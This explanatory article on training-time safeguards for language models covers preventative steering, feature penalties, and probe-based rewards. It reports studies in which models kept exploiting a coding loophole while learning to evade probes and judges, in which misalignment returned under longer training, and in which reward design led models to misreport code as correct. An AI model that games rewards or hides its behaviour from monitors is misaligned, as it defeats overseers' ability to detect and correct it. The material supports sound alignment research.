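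The developer adds the trait because training changes the weights only as far as it needs to in order to fit the data. Suppose a model's activations normally extend 1 unit along the direction for evil, and the model would predict a set of harmful answers best if they extended 5. The weights have to supply whatever the developer doesn't:

| Added during training | What the weights learn to add | Extent once the vector is gone |
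|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 |
| −2 | 6 | 7 |

With 4 units of the vector added, the model fits the data without learning the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation, that adding the vector removes the need for the model to shift in that direction. With 6 units added, training shifts the weights in the opposite direction, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it started with.

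The last row shows why subtracting the trait during training can backfire. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Steering with a random vector of the same size lowered misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt used one model and ran each condition once, but the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

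Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, independently tested preventative steering. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 5,400 harmful examples from each of four fields, with and without a vector for evil.

| Training data | General misalignment, no steering | With steering | Harmful answers in the trained field, no steering | With steering |
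|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering reduced general misalignment by 97% on average, but except in coding, the model also learned much less of the harmful task. Steering didn't impair learning on harmless tasks. After training to answer questions in Faroese, the steered model got 48.8% correct, slightly more than the unsteered model's 41.6%.

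The results were different for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the ones that earn the highest rewards. Without steering, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on maths problems. With a weak vector it stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. The vector probably made the answers the model was learning from worse, which can't happen when the developer supplies them.

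Kaczér and colleagues got nearly the same protection by mixing in ordinary harmless examples. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and added 5% to the training data. General misalignment fell by 94%, and the model learned the harmful tasks about as well as it did without any safeguard. This looks like the better starting point for most developers because it doesn't involve changing activations.

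Preventative steering compares well with steering a finished model. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi taught a Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its original training. It learned 93% of them but also became more likely to make things up. Steering the finished model corrected this, but the model could then recall only 37% of the facts. With preventative steering, which also corrected the problem, the model could recall 79% and lost no general knowledge. On harmless medical data, preventative steering reduced sycophancy and fabrication to nearly zero, below their original levels, as in the table's third row.

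However, a November 2026 audit by Tang, Murillo and colleagues, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found much weaker suppression. They steered three models while training them on data that encouraged sycophancy or fabrication, then removed the steering vector and tested the models. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, the traits still ranged from 28 to 95%, so the models had learned a good deal of the trait. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

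The steering also affected refusals. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, steering against invention reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, although invention fell only to 77.3%. Fine-tuning on the invented answers had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the steering vector may mostly have counteracted that. But steering a Llama model against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a general-knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points with steering strength, so someone checking only those scores would have missed both effects. Each figure comes from a single run.

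### When longer training brings the trait back

A trait's absence right after training doesn't mean that the method will keep working. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this with a penalty on sparse autoencoder features. They found 20 features at layer 20 of a Llama model that could both cause misalignment and reverse it, and compared their strength $z$ with that in a frozen copy of the original model. For features that promote misalignment, the training loss was

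$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E} \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; z_k^{\text{new}} - z_k^{\text{frozen}}\big)^2$$

Features that counteract misalignment had the same penalty in reverse. The penalty therefore applied only when training pushed a feature in the unsafe direction.

Across six kinds of harmful data, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. It also increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and reduced performance on the trained task by 4% in relative terms. In the researchers' own comparison, it had a better trade-off than preventative steering. But misalignment gradually returned when they trained for more epochs, even with strong penalties.

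Freezing all the layers after layer 20 didn't stop the misalignment from returning, so those layers hadn't simply learned to work around the penalty. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with the original model's did remove it. A new search at that layer found more features that could control the misalignment, and it stayed lower when the researchers penalised those too. The model had evidently come to produce the misalignment through features other than the 20 penalised at first. Developers who use any of these methods should therefore also test models trained for longer than planned.

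### Rewarding a good score

A probe's score can also tell the model which of its answers were good. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $R_i$. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R$$

Here $\bar R$ is the group's average reward. A developer can use the probe's score $s$ as the main reward, or subtract it, scaled by $\lambda$, from the task reward, $R_i = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda s_i$.

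In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire used probe scores as the reward to train a Gemma model with 12 billion weights to invent fewer facts. Probes flagged claims that were probably false, and the model had to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections. These were trained to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and cost about a ninetieth as much. The reward multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so the model couldn't earn a high reward by writing nonsense that the probe scored highly.

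The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. With the probes switched off after training, the reduction was only 10%. The other 48 percentage points depended on the probes still running, with corrections inserted as the model wrote. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 of those points, and the other 35 came from the corrections making later mistakes less likely.

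That 10% seems to be a real improvement. Gemini judged the answers using web search, so the evidence doesn't rest on the probes' scores. The model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so its answers hadn't just become vaguer. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose its answers 50.9% of the time, so their quality hadn't obviously suffered. The largest loss on standard tests was 2 points, on general knowledge.

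### Penalising a bad score

A model can reduce the penalty by stopping the behaviour, or by continuing it but representing it in a way the probe doesn't detect. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied when each happens. They trained a small Qwen model on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them, and repeated each set-up ten times.

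Their rewards show why a detector has to remain accurate throughout training. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned 3 more, honestly or not. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cheating, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts and subtracts 3 points each time. The model could solve about 35% of the problems when cheating began to spread, so the average rewards were

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8 \qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

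Honesty pays better here. If the detector came to catch only 60% of cheating, cheating would earn 1.7 and pay better.

Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that made random errors, which gave the model nothing to exploit. These simulated detectors did as well as or better than a real probe and a language-model judge, even though the real detectors were at least as accurate before training. With the real detectors, most runs still ended in cheating, and models learned to keep cheating while setting off the detector less often.

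To tell a change in representation from a change in behaviour, the researchers had the trained model and its original version read the same text, and compared the probe's scores:

$$\text{drift} = s(h_{\text{trained}}) - s(h_{\text{original}})$$

| Score from the trained model | Score from the original | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The behaviour continues and the probe still works |
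| Low | High | The representation has changed |
| Low | Low | The behaviour has stopped, or the probe misjudges the text |

Only an independent check of the answers can settle the last case. Wong and colleagues could do this because they knew exactly what cheating looked like in each task.

They found drift even when the probe's score was only one part of an ordinary reward. This contradicts earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues (*The Obfuscation Atlas*), in which models shifted their representations when training optimised the probe's score directly. A developer can't assume that keeping the probe out of the loss function is enough to prevent drift.

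Several conditions made honest behaviour more likely. More frequent or heavier penalties reduced cheating but tended to increase drift. With the heaviest graduated penalty, 40% of runs deteriorated until nearly all the model's answers were wrong. Easier problems reduced cheating without any detector, because honest attempts earned more reward. All ten unmonitored runs ended in cheating on the hard problems, compared with 60% on the easiest set. More capable judges also remained more effective during training, although all the judges had looked similar before it.

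The researchers then combined a more sensitive detector and easier problems with either a stronger judge or a different use of the probe. In a medical task that rewarded agreeing with patients, this reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that rewarded detailed but invented biographies, the judge suppressed cheating completely, but the probe barely reduced it. The probe had caught 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that arose as the model learned to cheat.

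Rewards can also produce dishonesty when no detector is involved. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave models a guaranteed reward $b$ for calling a program correct, and a reward $r$ for calling it buggy and supplying an input that made it fail. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, an honest attempt on a buggy program has an expected reward of $pr$. When $pr$ was above $b$, no run ended with the model calling nearly every buggy program correct. But increasing the reward for an honest verdict does not always help. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

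In a related logic task, a probe trained before reinforcement learning could still detect the truth after the model had begun to bluff. The reward did not depend on the probe, so training did not directly push the model to make the truth harder to detect.

### Which safeguards researchers have tested

One proposed safeguard is to compute the score with a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes the answer, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Training can't change the copy's representations, so the trained model can improve its score only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues did this and saw no sign that their model had learned to evade the probe. After training, the reward probe worked equally well on the trained model's own activations. They caution that this might change with further training, and they didn't run the same experiment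 without freezing the copy, so the freezing's contribution is unknown. The frozen copy also reads only the text, so the probe can't detect an intention that the trained model's words don't reveal.

Developers can also hold out a detector, using it only to check the result and never training against it. Wong and colleagues tested this with language-model judges. The accuracy of the judge they trained against fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three held-out judges fell by 30 to 34%. The held-out judges shared many of the first one's weaknesses, so passing their checks was weak evidence that the cheating had stopped. A different kind of held-out detector, such as Goodfire's fact-checker with web search, might be more independent, but it can also share errors with a probe that learned from its labels.

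A third proposal limits how far the model can drift from the original. The usual way is to add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions differ:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new},\ \text{original})$$

Kaczér and colleagues found that this reduced emergent misalignment by about 90% in each of their four fields. But it stopped the model from learning to do algebra with redefined symbols, a harmless task that requires very different answers from the original model's. They also tried penalising changes in the activations instead, which had almost no effect on misalignment at the strength they used. Wong and colleagues included a KL penalty in all their runs, but most of those with simple detector penalties still ended in cheating, so a mild limit on drift isn't enough on its own.

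Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them was the clearest success against drift. The model then never receives a lower reward for setting off the probe, so training puts less pressure on its representations to change. Wong and colleagues measured no drift with this method. Some runs still ended with the model cheating in ways the probe had missed from the start, and dropping answers gave no benefit when the detector was a language-model judge.
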